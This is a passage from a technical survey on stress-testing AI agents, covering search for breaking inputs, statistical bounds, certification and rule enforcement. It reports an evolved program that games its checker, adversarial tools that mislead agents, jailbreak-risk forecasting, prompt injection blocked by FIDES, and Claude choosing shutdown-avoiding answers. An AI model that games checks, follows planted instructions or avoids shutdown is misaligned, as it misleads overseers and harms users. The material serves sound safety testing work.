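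Human checks show that automatic evaluation can overstate harm. In the computer-use study, people confirmed harm in 79.5 percent of a set of runs that the automatic evaluator had marked as harmful. In a further test on 30 of the most dangerous operating-system seeds, the evaluator reported harm from Opus on 28 seeds (93.3 percent), and people confirmed it on 17 (56.7 percent).

More search runs make gaps in a checker easier to find. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods that use a language model to write programs. One task asked for a program that schedules 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. Over forty runs, one method found a program that scored more than four times the previous best by scheduling one transaction and dropping the other 99, because the checker never tested whether the schedule was complete. Only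 two of the forty runs found this trick, so a tester who did only one or two runs would probably have missed it and trusted the checker.

### Many copies of one failure

Many of the failures a method finds may be versions of the same mistake. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones into clusters, and counted how many clusters each method reached. In the first study, random search reached more clusters than guided search on four of the six SafeQA models, despite finding fewer failures. On DeepSeek-V2, one of those four, random search reached 89 percent of the clusters and guided search reached 79 percent.

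The later study compared equal-sized samples of failures from each method. On average, samples from random search and the greedy diversity search each covered 78 percent of clusters, compared with 73 percent for four-way testing and 72 percent for plain guided search. On CarQA-I, four-way testing found more than twice as many failures as random search, but its samples covered only 28 percent of clusters, compared with 54 percent for random search.

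Comparing equal samples of failures is fair per failure, but it ignores any additional failures that guided search finds. A method that finds three times as many failures may reach more clusters in two hours, even if its failures are less varied. Counting the clusters reached by all the failures in a run shows what a method can find within a fixed budget. The clusters depend on the text of the request and the response, so two wordings that expose the same fault can fall into different clusters.

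In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) group failures by both the question and a description of what went wrong. At each step, their tree search either asks about a topic unlike those already covered (a broad move) or varies a question near a known failure (a local move). They tested 12 models on questions with checkable answers, so the results concern knowledge and reasoning more than actions. The share of broad moves ranged from 27 to 82 percent depending on the model and subject, and no fixed share consistently gave the highest error rate. For an agent, broad moves would look for new kinds of input combinations that cause failures, and local moves would test how far a known weakness extends.

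### What counts as an equal budget

Giving each method two hours can be unfair, because a slow server can reduce the number of tests in a run. Sorokin and colleagues repeated runs that were much slower than expected. The earlier study also reports failures as a share of tests, and guided search still did better on that measure, so its lead doesn't come only from running more tests. For agents, episodes or dollars would be a better unit for the budget than hours, as long as the total includes calls to the models that write and judge the tests.

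Tuning also costs money. Before the main comparison, Sorokin and colleagues tried several settings for deciding which failures enter the archive and kept the one that found more failures and more varied ones. Random search needs no such trials. They did not count the time these trials took against the diversity-seeking methods, which would otherwise have had less time in the main comparison.

Single runs are also unreliable. With GPT-OSS-120B on SafeQA, guided search averaged 155 failures over its six runs, with a standard deviation of 65, while random search averaged 21, with a standard deviation of about 6. That difference is large enough to distinguish from run-to-run variation, but differences between two guided methods often aren't.

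The ranking can depend on how many runs each method gets. Oved and colleagues gave each of their methods 40 runs of 200 steps and calculated the expected best score for fewer runs. On a task about sending data between computers cheaply, the method EvoX ranked last of three with one run and first with 40. When only the best result counts, a method whose scores vary more between runs gains more from repetition. The same should apply to a search for the lowest success rate. The 40-run ranking is also uncertain, because each method's score is the best result from a single set of runs.

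They also found that neither many short runs nor a few long ones were always better. On a task about scheduling requests to language models, with a tenth of the full budget (800 proposals), EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and a rival method with 36 runs of 22. An agent test can rarely run 800 combinations for several episodes each. At the smaller budgets of agent tests, a published ranking of search methods is weak evidence about which will work best on a new agent.

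### More failures or a lower minimum

The evolutionary studies count failing requests. The worst-case success rate instead depends on the lowest success probability for each task, so a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose one search finds 200 combinations on a single difficult task, each of which makes the agent fail 30 percent of the time. Another finds one combination on each of ten tasks, and each makes the agent fail every time. The first search finds more failures, but the second shows that the worst-case success rate is zero on ten tasks.

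A search that is scored by how many failures it finds does best by staying where failures are common. To estimate the worst case, a search has to move on once it has a reliable low score for a task and spend the remaining episodes on tasks that still look robust. The evolutionary searches also run each request only once, which isn't enough to estimate a success probability.

To compare how well the methods find worst cases, a tester would give each one the same tasks, perturbation set and number of episodes per task. The tester would then rerun the most damaging combination each method found for each task. The better method is the one whose combinations give the agent the lower average success rate in these new runs. The random baseline should draw combinations without repeats, because repeats waste episodes and make the guided search look better than it is. None of the studies here ran this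 comparison on agents that complete long tasks.

### Finding the smallest breaking combination

A search often ends with a combination that contains more changes than the failure needs. If the rebooking agent fails with all four changes on, the tester can remove them one at a time:

| Change removed | Combination tested | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | 0111 | Fails | Leave it out |
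| Renamed tool | 0011 | Succeeds | Put it back |
| Delayed reply | 0101 | Succeeds | Put it back |
| Irrelevant document | 0110 | Fails | Leave it out |

That leaves the renamed tool and the delay. Reduction also helps count distinct breaking combinations, since 200 failures that all reduce to this pair count as one.

Software testers call the automated version delta debugging. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) credits it to Zeller and Hildebrandt and calls its stopping point "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear. The method tries to discard large pieces first, which avoids many tests when the input is a document of a hundred paragraphs. With four changes, halving doesn't help. Splitting them into 1100 and 0011 separates the renamed tool from the delay, so the agent succeeds with either half alone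 and the method has to try smaller pieces.

A 1-minimal combination may not be the smallest one that causes the failure. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses the method to shorten agents' instructions, states a stronger guarantee that no smaller part of the result would have the same effect, but only for cases where adding parts never undoes that effect. Agents can violate this condition. For example, an agent might fail under 1111 and 1100 but succeed whenever exactly three changes are on. Removing any one change from 1111 then stops the failure, so the reduction ends with four changes although two are enough. When a combination contains only a few changes, the tester can avoid this problem by running every subset, which takes 16 tests for four changes.

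Randomness can lead the tester to keep a harmless change or discard an essential one. Suppose the essential pair makes an agent fail 60 percent of the time, and removing either member lowers that to 10 percent. If the tester removes a harmless change and runs the agent once, the agent has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, which would lead the tester to put the change back. If the tester removes an essential change, the agent still has a 10 percent chance of failing. The tester would then discard that change and go on reducing a combination that hardly affects the agent.

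Running each candidate ten times and accepting a removal only if at least four runs fail cuts these errors to about 5.5 and 1.3 percent. Reducing a combination of ten changes this way takes at least 100 episodes, or about $360 at the Claude Opus 4.1 rate used earlier.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which shortens the examples in prompts, accepts a reduction only if the model gives matching answers when run again. Its possible verdicts are "preserved", "lost" and "unresolved". Requiring two matching runs is sensible for nearly deterministic output, but an agent that fails 60 percent of the time would fail twice in a row only 36 percent of the time, so most harmless changes would stay in. For agents, "unresolved" is more useful as a signal to run the candidate again. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) describes another variant, ProbDD, which estimates how likely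 each part is to belong in the final result and uses those estimates to decide what to remove next.

The reduced combination needs fresh runs of its own, like any other combination that a tester picks for its low score.

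## Estimates from random sampling

A tester can estimate how often an agent fails by drawing combinations of perturbations at random from a particular distribution and counting the failures. From the same sample, the tester can calculate a statistical bound on the failure probability, which holds with stated confidence and only for that distribution. A search, by contrast, is used to find out whether any combination breaks the agent.

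### When every sampled episode succeeds

Suppose a tester draws n combinations independently from the same distribution, runs the agent once on each and sees no failures. If each episode fails with probability f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If the true failure probability were higher than f, n successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the tester can report f as a 95 percent upper bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f when f is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

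The table applies the formula to the 1,048,576 combinations from earlier (ten perturbations with four settings each). It assumes that every combination is equally likely to be drawn and that the agent either always succeeds or always fails under a given combination. The costs use the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 rate of $3.61 an episode.

| Episodes, all successful | Upper bound on failure rate | Breaking combinations that could remain | Cost |
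|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 100,000 | $108 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,900 | $361 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 10,400 | $1,083 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,140 | $3,610 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,050 | $10,830 |

If the agent succeeds on all 300 randomly drawn combinations, that is good evidence that it fails on less than 1 percent of the set, but about 10,400 combinations could still break it every time. If only one combination breaks the agent, 10,000 distinct random draws have less than a 1 percent chance of including it. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 996,000 draws.

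How quickly random sampling finds a failure depends on how many settings the failure requires. In this set, a failure that requires two particular settings occurs in one of every 16 combinations, and 300 random draws will almost certainly include it. One that requires five particular settings occurs in one of every 1,024, and 300 draws have about a 25 percent chance of including it. Random sampling therefore needs few draws to find failures caused by pairs of changes, but it is a poor way to find those that depend on many settings at once.

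A real agent can succeed on a combination in one run and fail on it in another, so f is an average failure rate over combinations. A 1 percent failure rate could mean that 1 percent of combinations always cause failure or that every combination causes it 1 percent of the time. If a combination counts as breaking when the agent fails on it more than half the time, the share of breaking combinations is at most twice f. After 300 successes, there could still be up to about 20,800 breaking combinations.

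The estimated failure rate is also an average over tasks. If each episode uses a task drawn at random from a set of 500, an agent that fails four of the tasks under every combination and passes the rest has a failure rate of 0.8 percent. That is within the bound for 300 successes, even though the agent's worst-case success rate on those four tasks is zero.

### Which distribution the tester samples

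When every combination is equally likely to be drawn, a typical episode contains seven or eight changes at once, because each of the ten perturbations has three severities and an "off" setting and so is on in three quarters of the draws. Most of an agent's real episodes may have only one or two changes. Only 436 of the 1,048,576 combinations have two changes or fewer, and 300 draws have about a 12 percent chance of including any of them. Success under eight changes doesn't guarantee success under two, because an extra change can prevent a failure.

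Sampling from real traffic has the opposite problem, because it can miss rare combinations. In the earlier traffic estimate for the rebooking agent, the renamed tool and the delay occur together once in 5,000 episodes, so 300 episodes have only a 6 percent chance of including the pair. Ten random draws from the sixteen combinations, each equally likely, have a 94 percent chance of including it. A tester should sample from traffic to estimate how often passengers will pay twice, and sample the combinations more evenly to look for the cause.

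### When some episodes fail

The rebooking agent fails about 2 percent of the time in ordinary traffic, so a sample of 300 episodes would contain about six failures. For samples with failures, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its one-sided upper bound is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur 5 percent of the time. With no failures, the bound reduces to the formula above.

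Software usually calculates the bound from the beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. With x failures in n episodes, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. Six failures in 300 episodes give a bound of 3.9 percent. A two-sided 95 percent interval for the same data, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side, runs from 0.7 to 4.3 percent.

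Testers have to fix the number of episodes in advance. An agent that fails 2 percent of the time has only about a 0.2 percent chance of passing 300 episodes in a row. But a tester who keeps going until such a run appears will get one after about 21,000 episodes on average, and reporting only that run would falsely bound the failure rate at 1 percent.

### A statistical certificate for choosing tools

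In *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) applied Clopper-Pearson bounds to agents that choose from a large collection of tools. They have since renamed the paper *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* and the method LLMCert-T. In their tests, a retriever picks the ten tools whose descriptions best match the request, and a language model selects one of the ten. Another language model, the generator, adds tools meant to make the first model choose badly.

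Each trial starts with a random request and runs for up to ten rounds. After each correct choice, the generator writes a new set of tools in response to what the model chose. The trial fails at the first mistake and succeeds only if the model chooses correctly in every round. Each trial is therefore a single success or failure, and the outcomes are independent because the generator adapts only within a trial and starts afresh for the next.

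Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each kind of added tool. When Gemma 3 4B generated the added tools and Llama 3.1 8B chose which tool to use, about 180 trials succeeded with misleading alternatives that didn't do the job, giving a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 0.20 on the success rate. The bound was also 0.20 for near-duplicates of the right tool, 0.65 for tools that demanded administrator rights, 0.73 for tools whose descriptions provoked a refusal, and 0.75 for tools with a related but different purpose. Without added tools, Llama chose correctly 77 percent of the time.

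The current version reports upper bounds on success, but the first version described its results as lower bounds. An upper bound of 0.20 is strong evidence of fragility, because the agent very probably succeeds in no more than 20 percent of trials. An upper bound of 0.98 would not show that an agent is robust, because its true success rate could be far lower. Showing robustness requires a lower bound, which is about 0.16 for 180 successes in 1,000 trials.

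This upper bound also limits worst-case success from above, as the re-tested score of a single combination does. A lower bound would not carry over to the worst case, because a stronger generator could reduce success below it.

Repetition probably explains little of the drop from 77 to 18 percent, even though the first figure covers one choice and the second covers up to ten. If each choice were independent, an agent that chose correctly 77 percent of the time would pass ten rounds only 7 percent of the time, even if the added tools were harmless. But Llama still passed about 72 percent of ten-round trials with the related-purpose tools, which suggests that it usually makes the same choice for the same request. The upper bound for misleading tools was also 50 percent after a single round, which can be compared fairly with the clean rate.

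With near-duplicates, the retriever causes part of the failure. In 89 percent of the ten-round trials, the copies pushed every suitable tool off the list of ten, so the model could not choose correctly. With misleading tools, Yeon and colleagues also ran a test in which they put a correct tool back on the list whenever none was there. The upper bound rose only to 0.43, so the model often chose wrongly even when a correct tool was available.

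The bound also depends on the judge's accuracy. In a human check of 40 misleading-tool trials, the judge model wrongly passed one and wrongly failed one. Yeon and colleagues adjust for the wrong passes, which lowers the bound from 0.20 to 0.18. But wrong failures matter more for an upper bound because they make the agent look worse than it is. Correcting only for wrong failures, at the same rate, would raise the bound to about 0.23. The agent is still clearly fragile, but the 95 percent confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for the judge's mistakes.

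Yeon and colleagues call the result "statistical certification for a declared deployment distribution". The declared distribution includes the generator model, its prompts and settings, the number of tools it adds and the lists of words it may attach to them. Changing any of these requires a new bound. When the number of added tools rose from five to ten, for example, the bound for misleading tools fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Tool descriptions have no measure of distance like the pixel limits used for images, so they sample from a distribution instead of proving a result for every possible description.

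### Why guided searches need different estimates

The simple bounds assume that every test has the same chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. A guided search breaks this assumption by design. For the rebooking agent, a random pair of changes has a one-in-six chance of being the renamed tool and the delay. Once the search has chosen the renamed tool and is looking for a second change, its chance of choosing the delay is one in three. The earlier successes came when failure was less likely, so an estimate based on them is too low for the next test.

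Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Blackbox fuzzing generates inputs without looking inside the program. Greybox fuzzing records which parts of the code each input reaches, then keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more. The residual risk is the probability that the next input will reveal an undiscovered bug.

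Even when no test has failed, the code that the tests reached gives some information about this risk. A new bug involves something that no earlier test has triggered, so the residual risk is at most the probability that the next input triggers something new. The Good-Turing estimator estimates this probability by dividing the number of pieces of code that exactly one test reached by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests reached four such pieces, the estimate is 0.004. When tests often reach new code, many pieces will have been reached only once, and the next test will probably reach new code too.

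The estimate is too high when one input reaches many new pieces at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th test enters a rarely used branch with about 1,000 pieces of code. The count of pieces reached once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one piece no other test reaches. Three of the 100 tests do, so their estimate is 0.03.

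Both methods are designed for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), the framework behind much of this work, assumes that the probability of each discovery doesn't change substantially during testing, but greybox fuzzing changes these probabilities constantly. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias and finds that blackbox estimators substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who relies on these estimators may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

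Estimators built for greybox fuzzing still make large errors. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs over 24 hours. One underestimated the probability of a new discovery by a factor of about 2,600 on average (on a logarithmic scale). The other two, including Lee and Böhme's own, overestimated it by factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimates waste testing time, but they are safer than underestimates for deciding whether to release the software.

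Agents have no exact equivalent of code coverage. A tester could group episodes by the sequence of tools the agent called and count the sequences that occurred only once. If 12 of 300 random episodes had a unique sequence, the estimated chance of a new sequence in the next episode would be 4 percent. But an agent can fail in a new way while repeating a sequence already seen, so this figure isn't an upper limit on the chance of a new failure. On long tasks, nearly every episode may have its own sequence, which would put the estimate close to 100 percent.

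With the simpler approach in LLMCert-T, a tester can treat a complete guided search as one trial, restart it many times from fresh random draws and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of searches that find a failure. At 25 episodes per search, 300 searches would take 7,500 episodes and cost about $27,000 at the Claude Opus 4.1 rate. The bound would describe how often this search finds a failure and wouldn't estimate how often users encounter one.

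### Predicting failures over many repeated runs

A 1 percent bound on the failure rate may not be low enough for an agent that will run a million times. The tester can measure rarer failures directly with a larger sample, or estimate their rate by assuming a pattern in the failures seen so far and extrapolating from it.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, sought to predict the share of harmful requests that would get a harmful answer from a model in at least one of N attempts. The same calculation applies to an agent that attempts each task N times, with failed runs in place of harmful answers. The share of tasks with at least one failure is then 1 minus pass^N.

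The obvious way to estimate the chance of at least one failure in N runs is to calculate it from each task's failure rate in a small sample. This can underestimate the risk for tasks that didn't fail in the sample. If a task has no failures in 100 runs, its measured rate is zero, so its predicted chance of failure is zero for any N. But its true rate might be 0.5 percent, and 1,000 runs would then almost certainly include a failure.

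Feng and colleagues instead assume that the rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Given its own rate, each task produces independent successes and failures, a combination that statisticians call a beta-binomial model. They estimate α and β from all the tasks together, so results on tasks that fail occasionally help to predict what will happen on those that have not failed yet. For large N, the share of tasks with no failure shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−α</sup>. If A<sub>n</sub> is the share with at least one failure after n runs, the prediction for N runs is

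A<sub>N</sub> ≈ 1 − (1 − A<sub>n</sub>)(n/N)<sup>α</sup>

Suppose 80 percent of tasks have failed at least once after 100 runs, and α is 0.3. The model predicts that after 1,000 runs this share will be 1 − 0.2 × 0.1<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 90 percent. With a larger α, the share of tasks that have never failed shrinks faster. Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their formula supports this reading.

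The test of the prediction model covered 159 harmful requests and twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge. The prediction model used 100 attempts per request to predict the result after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. However, nine of the twelve predictions were too low, one by 6 points. Anyone using the model to decide whether a system is safe should allow for this tendency to underestimate.

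The beta distribution also assumes that every task can fail, so the predicted share of tasks that fail always approaches 100% as N grows. If a fifth of the tasks can never fail, the predictions may be accurate for 1,000 runs but badly wrong for a million. The test by Feng and colleagues extended the data only tenfold, which isn't far enough to rule out this error.

### Predicting the worst of a larger sample

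The beta-binomial model predicts how many tasks will fail, but not how low the success rate falls under the worst combination. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) comes closer to predicting that. It estimates the probability that each of a few hundred queries produces an unwanted answer, then predicts the highest such probability among tens of thousands of queries from the same distribution. For an agent, each query would be a perturbation combination, and the probability would be the agent's failure rate under that combination.

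The method uses only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, because those carry most of the information about the extremes. Each probability p is converted to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues rank the ten scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They extend the line to rarer queries and convert the result back to a probability. The linear relationship comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. This relationship holds when the top of the score distribution behaves like a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for extremes.

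Suppose, as an invented example, that the most damaging 1 percent of combinations have failure rates of at least 0.1 percent, and the most damaging 0.1 percent have rates of at least 1 percent. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so making the combination ten times rarer multiplies −log p by two thirds. Extending the line applies the same factor to each further tenfold step. The most damaging combination in 10,000 would then have a −log p of 1.33, which is a failure rate of 4.6 percent, and the most damaging in 100,000 would have a −log p of 0.89, or 13 percent.

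Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same predictions, the other 28 percent were wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method understated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

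Those large errors concern very small probabilities, because the main experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers and checked them for a key word. The average error in that experiment was about 17 percentage points, and in three cases out of four the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

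In another experiment, closer to accidental perturbations, Jones and colleagues varied the system instructions and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would avoid a shutdown. The forecasts had an average error of 5 points overall. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability of a misaligned answer above 50 percent, which is when a tester would most need the forecast.

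The method would be expensive to apply to agents because a tester has to estimate an agent's failure rate from complete episodes, whereas Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a sentence from the model in a single step. A hundred runs on each of 1,000 combinations would cost about $361,000 at the Claude Opus 4.1 rate. The tester could save money by dropping combinations that are clearly not among the worst ten, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

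Extrapolating from 1,000 sampled combinations to all 1,048,576 is an increase of about a thousandfold, the largest that Jones and colleagues tested. The prediction also depends on failure rates rising gradually towards the worst case. Suppose one combination makes the agent fail every time and all the others make it fail 2 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss that one combination, and accurate measurements of the sampled combinations would produce a forecast close to 2 percent.

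## What formal guarantees prove about agents

Sampling can show that breaking combinations are rare, but it can't show that there are none. A formal guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds for every member of a stated perturbation set. If D is the set, M the agent and R a check that returns 1 when the property holds, the claim is

R(M(d)) = 1 for every d in D

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the problem in this form for neural networks. The property could be success on the whole task but is usually narrower, such as "the label stays the same" or "no refund goes to an account the passenger didn't name". A tester can try to prove the property by running every case, calculating bounds through the network, taking a vote over noisy copies of the input, or enforcing a rule with ordinary software outside the model.

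### Running every case

If the perturbation set is finite and the agent always does the same thing with the same inputs, exhaustive testing is a proof. Sixteen successful episodes, one for each combination, would prove that the rebooking agent completes its task under all of them. The covering array's five tests would not prove this, because they leave out eleven combinations.

Few agents are that repeatable. The model, the tools and the simulated customer would all have to behave identically every time, and turning off the model's randomness doesn't ensure that. For an agent that varies, running every combination gives a statistical bound on the failure rate under each one. If the agent passes 300 episodes out of 300 under each of the sixteen combinations, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 2 percent of the time under every one of them. That takes 4,800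 episodes, which cost about $17,300 at the Claude Opus 4.1 rate.

A tester who can only run the agent and look at the results cannot rule out that an untested combination will fail. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that the number of tests needed in the worst case therefore grows in proportion to the size of the set of possible combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token messages, so a proof that covers all of them has to use something besides test results.

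### Bounds through a network

Someone who has the network's weights can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs. The simplest method uses intervals. Suppose part of an agent computes the score 3a − 2b and, if the score is positive, checks the reservation before retrying. The allowed perturbations can move a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.6.

lowest score = 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3

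highest score = 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.5

The score is positive throughout, so two calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

These limits are exact because each input appears only once. Deeper networks use the same inputs many times, and intervals don't record how the resulting values are related. Suppose the first layer also computes 2a − 2b, which lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and the second layer subtracts this from the first score. The result is a, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic gets a lower limit of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 by subtracting the highest second score from the lowest first score. These two scores can't occur together, because the lowest first score requires a to be 0.5 and the highest second score requires it to be 0.7. The upper limit, found the same way from the opposite extremes, is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. This range is eleven times as wide as the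 true one and includes negative numbers, so the proof fails even though the property is true.

Each further layer can add slack of this kind. A related method bounds how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, then multiplies those bounds. If each of thirty layers can at most double a change, the combined bound is more than a billion. Training could keep the factors small, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would prevent the sharp attention a model needs for step-by-step procedures.

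Tighter methods track how the values in a layer depend on one another, and split the input range into smaller pieces where the bounds are still too loose. Transformers, the networks behind LLMs, are harder to bound than older designs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes this to attention, the step that computes how much each word matters to each other word. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then turns the results into weights with a curved function called softmax.

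Published bounds therefore tend to concern small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 and certifies the behaviour of single components. On BERT-tiny, bounds that covered every small change around an input were too loose to distinguish two attention components, but bounds for a set shaped around actual paraphrases did distinguish them. A perturbation set that closely fits the real changes can thus make a proof easier as well as more relevant.

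### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing doesn't require access to the model's weights. Suppose a classifier labels 20-word reviews as positive or negative. The tester hides 16 words at random, runs the classifier on the rest, and repeats this with many different random selections. The most common label becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier.

Suppose someone changes two of the twenty words. A copy that hides both looks the same as before, so its vote can't change. The chance that a copy hides both is 16/20 × 15/19, or about 63 percent, so the edit can shift at most 37 percent of the votes. If the original label had 90 percent, it keeps at least 53 percent and still wins. Three changed words could shift 51 percent of the votes, which could be enough to change the result. The certified radius for this review is therefore two words, whichever two someone changes and whatever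 they put there.

Hiding fewer words shrinks the radius. With ten words visible, a single edit could affect half the votes, so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee that the label survives one edit. But hiding more words makes the review harder to label correctly. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar method to decide whether prompts are harmful, chooses how much to hide by testing several values on a validation set.

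In practice the tester can't try every choice of visible words, so they estimate the vote share from a sample. If 920 of 1,000 sampled copies get the same label, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 95 percent confidence is just over 90 percent. The certificate then covers every edit of up to two words, but there is up to a 5 percent chance that sampling produces a bound that is too high. The guarantee is still stronger with respect to inputs than LLMCert-T's, which holds only on average over a declared distribution.

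The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who wants its protection has to run the vote on every real request. A thousand complete episodes for one passenger would cost $3,610 at the Claude Opus 4.1 rate. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. It also adds a classifier that sorts the model's free-form answers into categories so that they can be counted as votes.

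### From word swaps to language models

Much of the earlier work on text dealt with synonyms. A twenty-word sentence with four alternatives for each word has about 95 trillion versions, each a combination of small perturbations. In 2019, Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to cover all these combinations at once for small classifiers. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues applied random masking to text, also with small models.

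*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to GPT-3.5. It replaces masked words with synonyms in many copies of the input, discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, and counts the model's answers to the rest as votes. With 1,000 copies per input and 95 percent confidence, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for film review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Masking alone gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

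Two steps in the method make even these figures doubtful as guarantees about the original text. Before voting, a language model removes the less important words, and the radius applies to the shortened input. An edit could change which words the model keeps, and the certificate doesn't cover that. The formula also multiplies the possible shift in votes by a stability factor between 0 and 1. In the 20-word example, a factor of 0.5 would raise the radius from two words to six, so the certificate's soundness depends on the evidence for that factor.

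A radius of one to three words covers a typo or a synonym, but the passenger's reworded rebooking request changes far more words. These results also apply only to a single label or numerical answer, not to a series of actions.

### Rules enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can guarantee a property of an agent without any proof about its language model. Suppose the airline's booking tool rejects a second change fee on the same reservation. As long as every charge goes through that tool, no passenger pays the fee twice under any of the 1,048,576 combinations, and the airline can know this without running an episode. The worst-case success rate could still be low, because the agent might respond to the rejection by telling the passenger that the booking failed.

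*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a general system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Whatever the model writes inherits the most restrictive labels of everything it has read. Before a consequential tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. If the rebooking agent has read a web page with a planted instruction to send refunds elsewhere, its next refund call counts as untrusted and the program blocks it.

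That rule, if applied strictly, would severely limit an agent as soon as it opened a web page. FIDES therefore stores untrusted replies in variables, and the main model receives only the variables' names. The main model can call a second model, which has no tools, to read a variable and return an answer in a fixed format. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer based on an untrusted page, since one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

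Costa and colleagues prove that their system, FIDES, has a property called explicit secrecy, which means confidential data cannot flow directly into places where outsiders can read it. An outsider might still infer something about that data from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages and the tool descriptions can be trusted. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks. It also completed 8 percent more tasks with GPT-4o than a basic agent under the same enforcement. With the checks off, its extra mechanisms lowered task completion by 6.3 percent compared with the basic agent.

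These guarantees don't ensure that the agent does its task correctly. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread the user's intentions even when all its data is trusted. The "processing" notice comes from the airline's own system, so FIDES would let the rebooking agent submit the form a second time unless someone had written a rule against duplicate charges.

Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate that approves or blocks actions cannot be extended to guarantee success. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety rules, meaning rules whose violation is complete at some definite step, such as a rule against charging twice. The gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation," because it can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were about to confirm it. Success on a task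 has the same "eventually" form, so the gate can refuse a wrong booking but can't make the agent produce the right one.

Guarantees are also weaker for rules that depend on meaning. Only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information, so the strongest possible guarantee is a limit on how often the gate misses a violation, under stated assumptions about the cases it will receive. A gate that blocks everything meets any such limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that enforcement can be no better than the formal policy being enforced, and agents mostly work from plain-language instructions that nobody has translated into a formal policy.

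### When a tool's reply may be wrong

The gates described so far check the data as it arrives. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) tests whether an action would still be allowed if the tool's reply were slightly wrong. It builds an uncertainty set of possible replies around the one received, allowing for at most one wrong category, such as an outdated source label, and for numerical fields within a distance of 0.10 on a normalised scale. The gate allows the action only if the policy permits it for every reply in the set.

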